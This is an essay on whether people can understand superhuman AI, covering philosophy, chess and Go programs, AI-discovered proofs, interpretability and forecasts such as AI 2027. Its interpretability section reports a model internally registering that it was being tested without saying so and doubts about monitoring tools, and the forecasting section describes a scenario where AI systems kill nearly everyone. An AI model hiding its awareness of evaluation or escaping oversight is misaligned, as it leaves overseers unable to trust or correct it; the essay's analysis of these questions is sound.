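Memory may run out even sooner. Michael Nielsen replied to Sullivan on the mailing list that two machines can compute the same things in principle and still need very different resources. His example was a quantum computer, which stores information in qubits, the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits. To describe the state of 300 qubits in full, an ordinary computer has to keep track of 2^300 numbers, or about 2 × 10^90. The visible universe contains only about 10^80 atoms, so no human could follow such a machine step by step, however much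 paper they had.

Yet Nielsen didn't rule out that people can understand quantum computers. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised a method for factoring large numbers on one, and proved that it would work, before anybody had a machine to run it on. Nielsen compared Shor's reasoning to the physics of heat, which doesn't track individual molecules, and thought people might find similarly general principles for superhuman minds.

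Explanations are usually much shorter than the processes they explain, which supports Deutsch's view more than emulation does. Emulation would also be a poor way to gain understanding. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle imagined answering questions in written Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding a word. A person who works through a superhuman program by hand might likewise produce its conclusions without understanding them.

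But some explanations may be too long for anyone to read. A person who reads 240 words a minute, eight hours a day for sixty years, can read about 2.5 billion words. English Wikipedia has roughly 5 billion. Each paragraph of an explanation that long might be easy to understand, but nobody could read them all, let alone remember them. A team could divide up the explanation, with each member understanding a part and trusting colleagues for the rest. It is debatable whether humanity would then have understood it.

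Vlerick (2014), in *Biological constraints do not entail cognitive closure*, argues that the pessimists confuse what a mind can do unaided with what it can do with assistance. This is a fair criticism of arguments that infer the limits of science directly from the size of the brain. Hardly anyone can multiply two 100-digit numbers in their head, but that has never held mathematics back. However, assistance helps only if a person can understand some part of the result while it is still useful.

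The more basic weakness in Deutsch's position is the step from computing to explaining. A laptop made in 2000 was a universal computer, but it couldn't discuss a novel because nobody had yet written the program. A suitable program can exist without a machine having it or being able to find it. Deutsch sees this, and holds that human minds do have the program for creating and understanding explanations. His evidence is mostly our record of success, which is remarkable, since evolution did nothing to prepare us for general relativity. But until recently, every explanation anyone tried to teach had been thought of by a human, so this record could not have revealed an explanation that no human can follow.

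Deutsch also argues that believing in a realm beyond human explanation is no better than believing in magic. That seems wrong, because a tax return is beyond a dog's understanding without being magical. He would answer that dogs are below the threshold for understanding explanations and we are above it, but this assumes that there is only one threshold, which is the point in dispute.

Neither side has proved its case. Universality gives a decent reason to doubt that human understanding has a sharp boundary, but much less reason to expect that people will understand any particular idea within a year or a lifetime. An explanation that would take 400 years to learn would be effectively incomprehensible to someone trying to follow events.

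### Having a theory without grasping it

Vlerick and Boudry think McGinn goes wrong because the word "understand" has two meanings. In one, people understand something if they have an accurate theory of it. In the other, they understand a theory if it makes sense to them. Someone can lack either kind of understanding and have the other, which gives four combinations:

| | The theory makes sense to people | It never makes intuitive sense |
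|---|---|---|
| **People have the true theory** | The Earth goes round the Sun | Quantum mechanics, perhaps |
| **People don't have it** | Ptolemy's astronomy, in which the Sun goes round the Earth | Consciousness, according to McGinn |

Quantum mechanics is their main example of a theory that people have without grasping it. According to the theory, a particle can be in two places at once, which physicists call a superposition. A standard experiment shows how strange this is. A physicist sends single particles of light into a half-silvered mirror, which gives each one two equally likely routes. The routes meet at another half-silvered mirror, with a detector on each side of it. If the physicist blocks one route, a quarter of the particles reach the left-hand detector. If the apparatus is properly adjusted, opening the second route stops any from arriving there.

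A student can calculate this in one line. Quantum mechanics gives each route a number called an amplitude, and the chance of arrival is the square of the sum of the amplitudes for the open routes. For the left-hand detector, the amplitudes are ½ and −½. With one route open, the chance is (½)² = ¼, and with both open it is (½ − ½)² = 0. Hardly anyone feels they can picture how one particle takes two routes and cancels itself out. Yet physicists have used the same theory to calculate the strength of the electron's magnetism, and measurements agree with the calculated value to about one part in a trillion.

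Vlerick and Boudry argue that McGinn's evidence is mostly of the wrong kind. McGinn describes how bewildering it is to try to connect consciousness with the brain. This might show that the true theory would never make sense to us, but he concludes that we could never *have* it. His theory about parts and laws is a more serious argument, because it concerns how concepts work rather than how we feel. But quantum mechanics arguably goes beyond the limit that theory sets. Two particles can share a definite state when neither has one of its own, and physicists routinely work with such pairs.

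What seems impossible also changes. It once seemed absurd that the Earth moves, that invisible creatures kill people, or that solid objects are mostly empty space. Despite his pessimism, Nagel later warned in *Conceiving the impossible and the mind-body problem* (1998) that intuitions drawn from our own experience can mislead us about what is conceivable.

This doesn't show that people can discover every truth, and Vlerick and Boudry don't claim that it does. A theory that people can only calculate with may also be harder to improve, because scientists often find new ideas by having a feel for the old ones. But forecasters can still use a theory of the future that makes no intuitive sense to them, provided that it gives the right answers. If the thought of a world of superhuman machines makes someone's head spin, that reflects the limits of their intuition and doesn't show that no theory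 could describe such a world.

### Lives that nobody can picture

Even a perfect theory of a future society might not tell anyone what it would be like to live there. The philosopher L. A. Paul studies the everyday form of this problem in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Some experiences teach people something they could not have learned any other way, such as the taste of durian, a pungent tropical fruit. Some also change what a person cares about. Paul calls an experience transformative if it does both, and her examples include having a first child and the imaginary case of becoming a vampire.

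Paul thinks such experiences cause trouble for rational choice. The textbook method is to estimate how good each outcome would be for you, weight it by its probability, and choose the option with the best total. People who have never had a child can't estimate how good being a parent would feel. They can't rely on their present preferences either, because becoming a parent may replace them. She suggests that they ask instead whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

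Paul's critics answer that prospective parents can learn a lot from surveys of people who already have children. She replies that an average doesn't tell you how *you* will respond. This is a reasonable reply for an individual making a decision, but a forecaster often needs only the average. A town planner can predict how many school places a new estate will need even if neither the planner nor the future parents know what parenthood is like. Likewise, an audiologist can tell a woman who was born deaf which sounds an implant will probably let her detect, though neither of them can say what hearing will be like for her.

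Not knowing how a life feels makes prediction harder when the feeling affects what people do next. Suppose engineers offer a device that lets people share memories directly. A forecaster could estimate its price, its speed and how many units a factory can make. But how many people will keep using it after the first week depends on what sharing memories is like, and on whether trying it changes what they want. Until somebody has tried it, the forecaster has little to go on except comparisons with older inventions. After a few thousand people have tried it, the forecaster can count how many still use it.

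## What people have understood of superhuman play and proofs

For decades, people argued about whether they could understand a mind better than their own, but they had no such mind to examine. They now have something close in a few fields. Computers have been clearly better than any human at chess since about 2006 and at Go since about 2017, and in 2026 AI models began solving famous problems in mathematics. If people can't understand superhuman thinking, some of what these machines produce should still baffle experts who have studied it.

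### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to world champions

AlphaZero taught itself chess without human games, so it could have developed ideas that no human player had. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such ideas inside the program and then tried to teach them to people.

AlphaZero's neural network turns each position into a long list of numbers. The researchers assumed that a concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these lists, so that positions farther along the direction contain more of the concept. To find new directions, they used the search that AlphaZero carries out before each move. They took cases in which it clearly preferred one continuation to another, and looked for a direction v such that:

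v · a > v · b

Here a is the list of numbers for a position in the preferred continuation, b is the list for the matching position in the rejected one, and v · a measures how far a lies along v. Many directions can satisfy this condition, so the researchers chose one that uses as few of the numbers as possible.

A direction found in this way might represent something every chess player knows, or it might be noise. The researchers therefore kept only directions that fitted AlphaZero's games better than games between humans. They also tried to teach each concept to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero by training it on a few example positions, and dropped the concept if that version didn't then play better in other positions involving the same concept. These tests eliminated the great majority of candidates.

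The human pupils were Vladimir Kramnik, Hou Yifan, Maxime Vachier-Lagrave and Gukesh Dommaraju, each of whom has held a world title. They first tried to find the best moves in a set of positions, then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions, and finally tried new positions involving the same concepts. Nobody explained the concepts to them in words. All four did better in the last round than in the first.

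In the version that the journal PNAS published in 2025, Schut and colleagues call the study preliminary and small. The study had no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's answers, so part of the improvement may have come from getting used to the puzzles.

The study can't show whether AlphaZero has ideas that nobody could learn from examples, because the test on the weaker program would have removed them before any grandmaster saw them. The grandmasters saw only concepts that the program had learned from a few examples. If human minds were closed to AlphaZero's ideas, the grandmasters could still have failed to learn these concepts, but they succeeded.

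### Human Go after AlphaGo

In March 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Professionals have studied such programs' games and recommended moves ever since, so the professionals' own play is a much larger test than four grandmasters can provide.

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to estimate how much each move helped or hurt the player's chance of winning, compared with the move the program would have made. The quality of human moves rose significantly after superhuman programs appeared. Players also more often made moves that had not appeared in earlier games, and these new moves became associated with better play.

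Choi, Kang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, found a similar improvement in about 750,000 professional moves. Players made fewer and smaller mistakes, and the improvement was largest early in the game.

Better play in the opening doesn't prove understanding, because players would also improve there if they were partly memorizing. A professional can learn a program's favorite opening at home and play it without knowing why it works, and it would count as a new move the first time it appeared in a tournament.

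In some cases, though, players can explain what they learned in terms an amateur can follow. Go teachers used to warn against invading a corner early at the point three lines from each edge, because the invader gets a small territory while the opponent builds a strong wall facing the rest of the board. AlphaGo played this early invasion, and it is now routine. Professionals realized that the wall is worth less than they had thought, especially if the invader leaves out a customary exchange of moves that strengthens the wall.

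People have even come to understand a flaw in how a superhuman program plays Go. In 2022 researchers trained a program to look for weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. Its attacks showed that KataGo badly misjudged large groups of stones that form a ring. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur, learned to exploit this flaw and won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

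### The Jacobian counterexample

Mathematics is a harder test than a board game, because a new proof can require ideas that nobody has had. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns formulas that turn one point into another using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. At each point, a number called the Jacobian measures how much the formula stretches space. Where the Jacobian is not zero, two points very close together never land in the same place.

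Points far apart might still land on the same place. On a 400-metre running track, for example, a runner who has covered 100 metres is in a different place from one who has covered 101, but in the same place as one who has covered 500. The conjecture held that if the Jacobian of one of these formulas is the same nonzero number everywhere, no two points land on the same place, and another formula of the same kind reverses the first.

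In July 2026, work with Anthropic's model Claude Fable led to a formula in three dimensions for which this is false. It takes the point (x, y, z) to a point with these coordinates:

(1 + xy)^3 z + y^2 (1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)

y + 3x(1 + xy)^2 z + 3xy^2 (4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x^2 y − x^3 z

The map's Jacobian is −2 everywhere, yet the map sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), which anyone can check by hand in a few minutes. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced the result in a casual social media post. A Monash Lens article took its title, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, from the post. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) confirmed the result with a proof-checking program in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, an entry dated 20 July, the same date as the announcement.

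Finding the formula was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao explains why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), on his blog What's new, where he writes that the construction at first sight "appears like a massive miracle". For a formula of this size, the Jacobian could contain about 1,300 terms that vary from point to point, and all of them have to cancel. Each of the formula's three lines has only 120 coefficients to adjust, so a brute-force search would be very unlikely to succeed.

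Most of the miracle was gone by 21 July, when Tao posted his account. Other mathematicians had already found a geometric explanation, and he rewrote it with less specialised machinery. It starts from a fact about multiplication that schoolchildren could check:

u^2 v − v^3/4 = v (u − v/2)(u + v/2)

The left-hand side can be written as a linear factor times a quadratic one. Any of the three factors on the right can be the linear one, with the other two multiplied together to make the quadratic, so three different pairs have the same product.

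If one of these pairs changes very slightly, the three factors of the product barely change, so it is still clear which of them was the simple one. As on the running track, two pairs can therefore collide, giving the same product, only if they are far apart.

This could fail if the simple factor also divides the quadratic, or if someone doubles one member of the pair and halves the other, which leaves the product unchanged. One equation that the coefficients must satisfy rules out both cases.

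Five coefficients describe a pair, two for the linear factor and three for the quadratic. The equation removes one degree of freedom, and requiring the coefficient of u^2 v in the product to be 1 removes another, which leaves three. The allowed pairs form a curved three-dimensional shape inside a five-dimensional space, but the conjecture is about ordinary flat space.

Three ordinary coordinates label every point of the shape exactly once, and converting in either direction uses only addition, subtraction and multiplication. In these coordinates, multiplying the pair gives Fable's formula, apart from trivial changes. The three points that collide are the three ways of factoring u^2 v − v^3/4.

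Tao could verify the flattening step by algebra, but he had no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" of why it works. Of the three kinds of condition one could put on the product, only one gives a shape that flattens in this way. Someone who follows his account therefore understands why the formula has collisions and why they are far apart, but has to accept a calculation for the rest.

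In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen took a more elementary approach and explained less of the formula. They used simple properties to explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in it, but not the numbers in front of them.

### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The Jacobian counterexample is unusually short. Three months later, AI models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis with a long proof that was much harder to read.

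The hypothesis concerns a puzzle called 3-SAT. There are n switches and a list of rules, and each rule names three switches with a position for each. A rule is satisfied if at least one of its switches is in the named position. The task is to decide whether some setting of the switches satisfies all the rules. Trying every setting takes up to 2^n attempts, so each extra switch doubles the work. With a better method, the work might double only with every ten extra switches, or every hundred. In 1999 the computer scientists Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that such improvement has a limit, and that every method needs about 2^(cn) steps on the hardest puzzles, for some fixed c above zero.

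OpenAI's model found a method that has no such limit. As the puzzles grow, the number of extra switches needed to double the work keeps rising. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow described the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, and listed some of the theorems whose proofs relied on the hypothesis. Their conclusions may still be true, but they need new proofs.

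The method has no practical use. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that it is no better than trying every setting unless the puzzle has at least 2^131071 variables and clauses, a number with more than 39,000 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so nobody will ever see the method work, and people can understand it only through its proof.

OpenAI asked outside experts, including Impagliazzo, to help understand and check the proof before its release on 26 October. Impagliazzo found the first version completely unreadable, according to the Chinese report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* (许, 2026). The group prepared a clearer version before the release and planned another that people could read in full.

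By 28 October, two days after the release, two other researchers, Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali, had each posted a simpler proof, aiming for clarity rather than the fastest method. Fortnow recommended that readers start with O'Donnell's. Cook (2026) reported in *An elementary refutation of ETH* that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass had an elementary, self-contained proof of 18 pages by the end of November. Mazor and Pass used OpenAI's Astra extensively to study the problem and explore possible constructions, but credited the main ideas to themselves.

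Human mathematicians have taken much longer to simplify some of each other's proofs. The PCP theorem, a landmark of the same field, dates from 1992, and Irit Dinur found a much simpler proof about 13 years later. In another Computational Complexity post, *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow admits that he gave up on fully understanding the original proof, although he had heard its authors explain it. A machine's proof that a specialist can't follow should be compared with difficult human proofs, which specialists often can't follow either.

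Fortnow also recalls that in 1985, when he was a new graduate student, his adviser, Michael Sipser, gave him a difficult manuscript. He spent many hours checking every step. When he started to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition, and Fortnow had none. A proof-checking program such as Lean gives mathematicians the kind of confidence Fortnow got from checking every step. The simpler proofs give them more of the intuition Sipser asked for.

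Fortnow didn't foresee this work but could follow it, much as the chess novice can follow a champion's moves afterwards without being able to predict them. In 2022 he wrote that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his own proofs. Within five years it was finding proofs itself, and in Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026) he says he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

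### Understanding the proof and understanding the prover

Someone can understand a proof completely without knowing how its author came up with it. For example, Tao's account explains why Fable's formula works, but not how Fable arrived at it.

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the company's own refutation on 16 October with no human input. The model wrote 14 million tokens (word fragments) in the process, or about ten million words, which would take a full-time reader around three months. Anthropic's researchers then worked with Claude to turn the result into a readable paper, but the site that hosts it still lists the level of human understanding as "some parts".

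Even ten million words of notes may leave out much of the thinking. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what goes on inside AI models, long aimed to understand their mechanisms fully by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In December 2026, Lindsey explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved toward research that could help with safety within about 18 months. A complete account had proved difficult, and more of the models' thinking was happening without appearing in their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps.

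Google DeepMind's team made a similar change a year earlier, as Smith describes in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Both teams had practical reasons, since companies need to find out now why a deployed model misbehaved. So their decisions are only weak evidence that full understanding is out of reach.

One promising method translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe a list of internal numbers in words, and another to reconstruct the numbers from the description. If the reconstruction is good, the description must have preserved much of the information. The researchers used this method to find cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 internally represented that it was being tested, but its output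 did not mention this. Because the training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthful description, a description can sound plausible and still be wrong. Lindsey's team already uses such tools to monitor models but does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

Researchers had the same trouble understanding networks that were far less capable than people, so the obstacle doesn't seem to be superior intelligence, and these cases don't clearly support Vinge. In an image-recognition network from 2014, almost none of the neurons in the last layer had a role that researchers could easily identify. Cammarata reports in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that at least 99 percent have such a role after ordinary improvements to the design, with no change in the network's size or training data. He now thinks people can understand most neurons even in the largest models,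 though he calls this a working hypothesis. Knowing what each neuron responds to would still leave much to learn about how millions of them together found a proof.

People don't understand human mathematicians at the level of neurons either, but they can ask a mathematician how an idea came about and usually get a helpful, if incomplete, answer. Asking a model is less reliable because its account may not match what happened inside it. This matters most for predictions that depend on a system's goal, and less for theorems, which people can use safely without knowing the aims of whoever proved them.

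### Why the evidence is limited

Chess, Go and mathematics have clear rules, and in mathematics a computer can check the answer. This makes superhuman results easier to understand, because people who know that a result is correct can spend all their effort on finding out why. A superhuman plan for an economy would have no such guarantee, so if it didn't seem to make sense, people could not easily tell whether it was brilliant or mistaken.

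People also chose the questions, including the Jacobian conjecture and the Exponential Time Hypothesis, so the answers had to be in terms that mathematicians already used. A superhuman mind working on its own questions might develop concepts that answer no question people have asked, and those concepts would be the most likely to be incomprehensible.

People's success in following these systems is also weak evidence that they could follow minds that exceed ours as ours exceed a dog's, because the systems may not be far enough ahead of us. Models at two companies refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis within weeks of each other, and people simplified the proof almost at once, which suggests that the idea was not far beyond human reach. When OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts in October 2026, its model had solved fewer than 10 percent of the problems it was given, as Fortnow noted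 in Computational Complexity's *Open No More* (2026).

There is also a selection effect, because mathematicians started with famous results and wrote about the ones they managed to explain. An obscure result with a 300-page proof will attract few readers, and those who give up on it seldom publish the fact. Automatic proof-checking reduces this problem, because people can now collect results that are certainly correct and count how many nobody has explained. No one appears to have published such a count for the October manuscripts yet.

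### What would support Vinge's strong claim

A few results in chess do look incomprehensible. Computers have solved all positions with seven pieces or fewer by working backwards from every possible checkmate. In some of these positions, one side needs more than 500 moves to force a win. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé played through one 262-move solution and concluded that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

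But these moves came from a program that only fills in a gigantic table, not from a superior mind. A given move may have no explanation much shorter than the table itself. In that case, a superhuman mind would have no better explanation than Krabbé did. A result supports Vinge only if it has an explanation that a better mind can grasp and people can't.

Schut and colleagues' method suggests a way to look for a limit in human minds. Researchers could take ideas that one machine can teach another from a few examples, then try to teach them to human experts, allowing years of study, written explanations and help from AI tutors. If some ideas kept passing easily between machines but no expert ever learned to use them, that would be evidence of a limit in human minds, because the ideas would be known to be learnable. The evidence would be stronger if such ideas also made up a growing share of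 what machines discover.

Mathematicians could run a similar test by recording how long after a machine proves something a specialist can explain the main idea to a colleague without help. For the Jacobian counterexample, this took about a day. If the typical time rose to a year and then to ten, Vinge's milder claim, that progress will become less understandable, would be right. His strong claim, that some of it is beyond human understanding, would require results that people still couldn't explain after decades of trying, even though new machines learned them quickly.

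## Models and scenarios of a world after superhuman intelligence

Describing a world after superhuman intelligence is the obvious reply to the claim that nobody can. A physicist, an economist, a philosopher, several forecasters and Vinge himself have all tried. Their attempts range from limits that should apply to any intelligence to a month-by-month story, and the more detailed ones need many more assumptions.

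### Limits on any intelligence

In the 1998 exchange over Vinge's essay, the physicist Michael Nielsen took Vinge's word "unknowable" to mean unpredictable, and pointed out that a prediction doesn't have to be certain. Before the 1996 American presidential election, nobody could be sure that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but anyone who read the polls could give Clinton a high probability of winning. In Nielsen's view, a future is partly predictable whenever its possibilities are not all equally likely. Superhuman minds would make the future completely unpredictable only if they left us with no reason to expect any outcome more than another.

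People can judge some outcomes likelier than others without knowing anything about the future, so the probabilities need to rest on something that will still hold after superhuman machines arrive. Nielsen suggested the laws of physics and the theorems of computer science. For example, no signal travels faster than light, so a mind on Earth would have to wait at least six minutes for a reply from Mars, however intelligent both minds were.

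Quantum physics supplies a less obvious limit. Suppose that a machine could copy any state of a particle. It would turn a state A into AA and a state B into BB. Quantum mechanics is linear, which means that what the machine does to the combination A + B is the sum of what it does to A and to B. Leaving out a scaling factor, it would produce:

AA + BB

But two copies of A + B would be:

(A + B)(A + B) = AA + AB + BA + BB

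These are different, so no such machine can exist. Physicists noticed this in 1982, although they had known the necessary theory since the 1920s. There may well be more limits to discover in theories we already have.

The copying limit is less secure than purely mathematical limits because its proof assumes quantum mechanics, which a superhuman physicist might find to be wrong. One mathematical limit is that no program, even one written by a superhuman programmer, can correctly decide for every pair of four-dimensional shapes whether one can be continuously deformed into the other.

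Other limits are only assumptions that many experts share. AI models refuted one of these, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, in October 2026, 27 years after it was proposed. Anyone who had listed it as a limit that no machine could overcome would have been wrong.

One of Nielsen's examples mixes a proved limit with an assumed one. The problem is to compute the output of an enormous logic circuit from a compressed description of it. Nielsen wrote that computer scientists had proved that no computer, not even a quantum one, can do this efficiently. They had proved it only for ordinary computers that follow fixed steps. They had no proof for quantum computers, or even for ordinary computers that make random choices, though most experts expected the same limit to apply.

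Nielsen admitted that limits like these may not be very interesting, and he wasn't sure that anybody could say much about future politics or economics. But he offered one reason why parts of human life might stay about as predictable as they are now. Humans and bacteria can both be called the dominant species on Earth, because they mostly don't compete for the same things. Superhuman machines might likewise want things that people hardly use. Vinge agreed that this was plausible, but warned that some lesser superhumans might remain in our part of the world.

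### The Age of Em

Hanson, the economist who organised the 1998 exchange, went much further in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. An em, short for emulation, is a program that copies a particular person's brain, cell by cell, closely enough to think and act as that person would. Hanson assumed people will learn to make ems before they build human-level AI any other way. He then used standard economics, physics and social science to work out how ems would live, including their wages, cities, politics and love affairs.

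Hanson's prediction about wages follows from supply and demand. Suppose an em costs $5,000 a year to run and an em lawyer can earn $100,000. Whoever makes another copy of the lawyer gains $95,000 a year, so people keep making copies until competition pushes the lawyer's pay down to about $5,000. He therefore expected most ems to earn barely enough to pay for their own hardware. This could happen even if the average person would refuse such a life, because copies of one excellent lawyer who accepted it could fill the whole market. The argument assumes that nobody effectively restricts copying, though governments might well try to.

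Hanson also predicted that ems would crowd into a few dense cities, although software can run anywhere, because distance would delay their conversations. People hardly notice a delay of less than about a tenth of a second in conversation. Hanson expected typical ems to run about a thousand times faster than a human brain, so they would notice a delay of about a ten-thousandth of a second. Light travels 30 kilometres in that time, so two such ems could exchange a question and an answer without a noticeable delay only if they were within about 15 kilometres of each other.

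The distance over which ems (brain emulations) could work together without noticeable delay depends on the speed of light, which is a very firm premise, and on how fast the ems run, which is a guess about what will be economical. At ten times human speed, the distance would be 1,500 kilometres, enough for them to work together across a continent.

The most serious objection is that Hanson's starting assumption now looks wrong. He had asked AI experts how far their subfields had come toward human-level ability in the previous twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10 percent, which implied that covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries. This estimate extrapolated a trend from rough impressions, and AI has progressed far faster. Brain emulation remains distant. In 2024 scientists published a complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons.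 A human brain has about 86 billion, and emulating it would take more than a wiring diagram.

Even if ems came first, their minds might not stay humanlike for long. The competition that drives down their wages would also reward anyone who could edit out an em's boredom or its interest in its children. Hanson assumed that brains would be too complicated to alter much, at least at first. If he was wrong, his chapters on em love and friendship would soon be out of date.

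Some of the book's arguments hold without its starting assumption. A company can copy a trained AI model as easily as an em, so the argument about wages applies to any software that can do a lawyer's job. The argument about distance applies to any fast minds that need to talk to each other. But the predictions about feelings and family life depend on the assumption, because Hanson derived them from the fact that ems would begin as copies of humans. If other forecasts are similar, the predictions with the fewest premises are the most reliable.

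### Preparing without a detailed forecast

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what people should do before superhuman AI arrives, a question that requires less knowledge of the world afterwards. They expect that once AI can meaningfully replace human researchers, it could produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. They think this would happen even if AI didn't improve its own software and computing power soon stopped growing.

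Replaying the last century at ten times the speed gives a sense of that pace. The 13-day Cuban missile crisis would last about 31 hours. People would land on the Moon less than two and a half years after the bombing of Hiroshima. Presidents and parliaments would still think and argue at their usual speed, but they would have a tenth of the time for each decision.

Max More, a philosopher who took part in the 1998 exchange, expected slower change, "a Surge, not a Singularity". He argued that a superhuman mind would still need money and other people's cooperation, and would have to wait for the results of experiments. His objection is stronger for technologies that need factories or clinical trials than for those that need only thought, so progress would probably speed up unevenly.

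MacAskill and Moorhouse list the problems such a decade could bring, including AI takeover, new weapons, seizures of power, the treatment of digital minds, and competition for resources in space. They argue that people don't have to solve all of these in advance, because superhuman AI with good aims, if it becomes available, can help with many of them. But people shouldn't wait for that help if a problem will arrive first, if the chance to act will disappear early, if the first decisions will set a precedent, or if a solution takes a long time to put in place.

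Rules for mining asteroids, for example, may be much easier to agree on before anyone knows who would lose by them. A company that already owns a mine will fight any rule that threatens it, and a treaty can take a decade to negotiate, so it may not be safe to wait until someone can mine an asteroid.

Sorting problems this way requires some knowledge of the order of events, but not their dates or details. That makes it more robust than Hanson's forecast, although the order could be wrong too. The plan to leave problems for later also depends on whether people can tell if the AI has good aims, since its advice depends on them. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim that their list is complete, and its last item is "unknown unknowns".

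### AI 2027 and its checks

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) presents a dated scenario about a fictional company called OpenBrain. The company automates first its programming and then its research, and has superhuman AI by the end of 2027. In one ending the company races ahead and its AI systems eventually kill nearly everyone, and in the other it slows down and keeps control of them.

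The group wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They also ran about 25 exercises in which people played out how events might unfold, and got feedback from more than a hundred people. They called their task "impossible" and compared it to predicting how a third world war would go, but thought it worth attempting for the same reason armies rehearse wars.

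A scenario this detailed is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. If it contains twenty independent details and each is 80 percent likely, the chance of all twenty being right is about 1 percent. It should be judged by how far, and in which direction, reality departs from it. The authors considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, but their median dates were somewhat later.

The details do make it possible to check the scenario as time passes. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared it with events in 2025:

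| | *AI 2027* | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on a coding test, SWE-bench Verified, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annual revenue | $18 billion | about $20 billion (OpenAI) |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | by October 2025 (OpenAI) |
| Lead over rival companies | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

They estimated that the quantitative measures were progressing at about 65 percent of the predicted pace. By July 2026, further data had raised the estimate to about 75 percent. Most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule, though some were easy to get right. They graded their own predictions, but the independently run *AI 2027 Tracker* lists the evidence for and against each one.

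Their forecasts have moved a lot. Over 2025 they came to expect automation later. Then Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo's median date for AI that a company would choose to keep over its human programmers had moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) used METR's report on Anthropic to estimate that progress in November was 1.7 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help. That is five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of such a speed-up by November was below 4 percent in even the most aggressive version of their model. All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's entire research staff will probably arrive in 2027.

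This last change rests largely on one report about one company. The group also published quickly and warned that their modeling might contain errors. But experts who forecast AI full-time can change their expected dates by a year or more within a few months, so precise dates deserve little trust.

So far, events have tested only the part of *AI 2027* set before superhuman machines arrive, and that part relied most on extending existing trends. *AI 2027* describes its forecasts from 2027 onward as much less certain. The scenario shows that people can imagine a passage to superhuman AI and describe it clearly enough for others to dispute, but it is still unknown whether they can predict what follows.

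The forecast could also fail because people read it, as Marx's prediction may have. Lifland and colleagues concluded that companies should urgently pause or slow down the development of the most advanced AI. If governments and companies agree, the scenario may not happen.

### Vinge's four scenarios

Vinge (2005) recommended a different method that April in a talk at a conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals. He suggested working out several credible scenarios and watching for signs of which one was happening, as planners at the oil company Shell had done before the oil shock of 1973. He told his audience not to trust any trend extrapolation, "however sophisticated", or any single grand projection, although in 1993 he had used the hardware trend himself to predict when the singularity would happen.

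Three of his four scenarios were possible futures for Moore's law:

- Growth ends in catastrophe. Nearly everything comes to depend on similar computer chips, and something destroys them all at once.
- Growth levels off, perhaps because people can't manage software above a certain complexity. Programmers spend their lives maintaining old code.
- Growth continues long enough to produce superhuman minds.

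In the fourth scenario, which doesn't match any hardware curve, governments use computers to enforce the law everywhere. Vinge thought the singularity was the likeliest scenario that wasn't a disaster. He gave it the most space, but began his remarks on software after the singularity with the line "A tadpole speculates on wetlands management."

In his 1998 replies, Vinge had already described how to tell the second scenario from the third. He would bet on progress levelling off if people kept engineering software step by step, but he thought the singularity was more likely if the most powerful systems came from less predictable methods that resembled biology. He thought that in ten or fifteen years it might be best to describe such systems in biological terms.

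This sign was well chosen. In 2012, fourteen years later, a neural network trained on examples won a major image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and developers now train the most capable systems instead of writing out their rules. Someone watching for this shift would have had a reason to change their probabilities years before chatbots became popular, though it doesn't prove that superhuman minds will follow.

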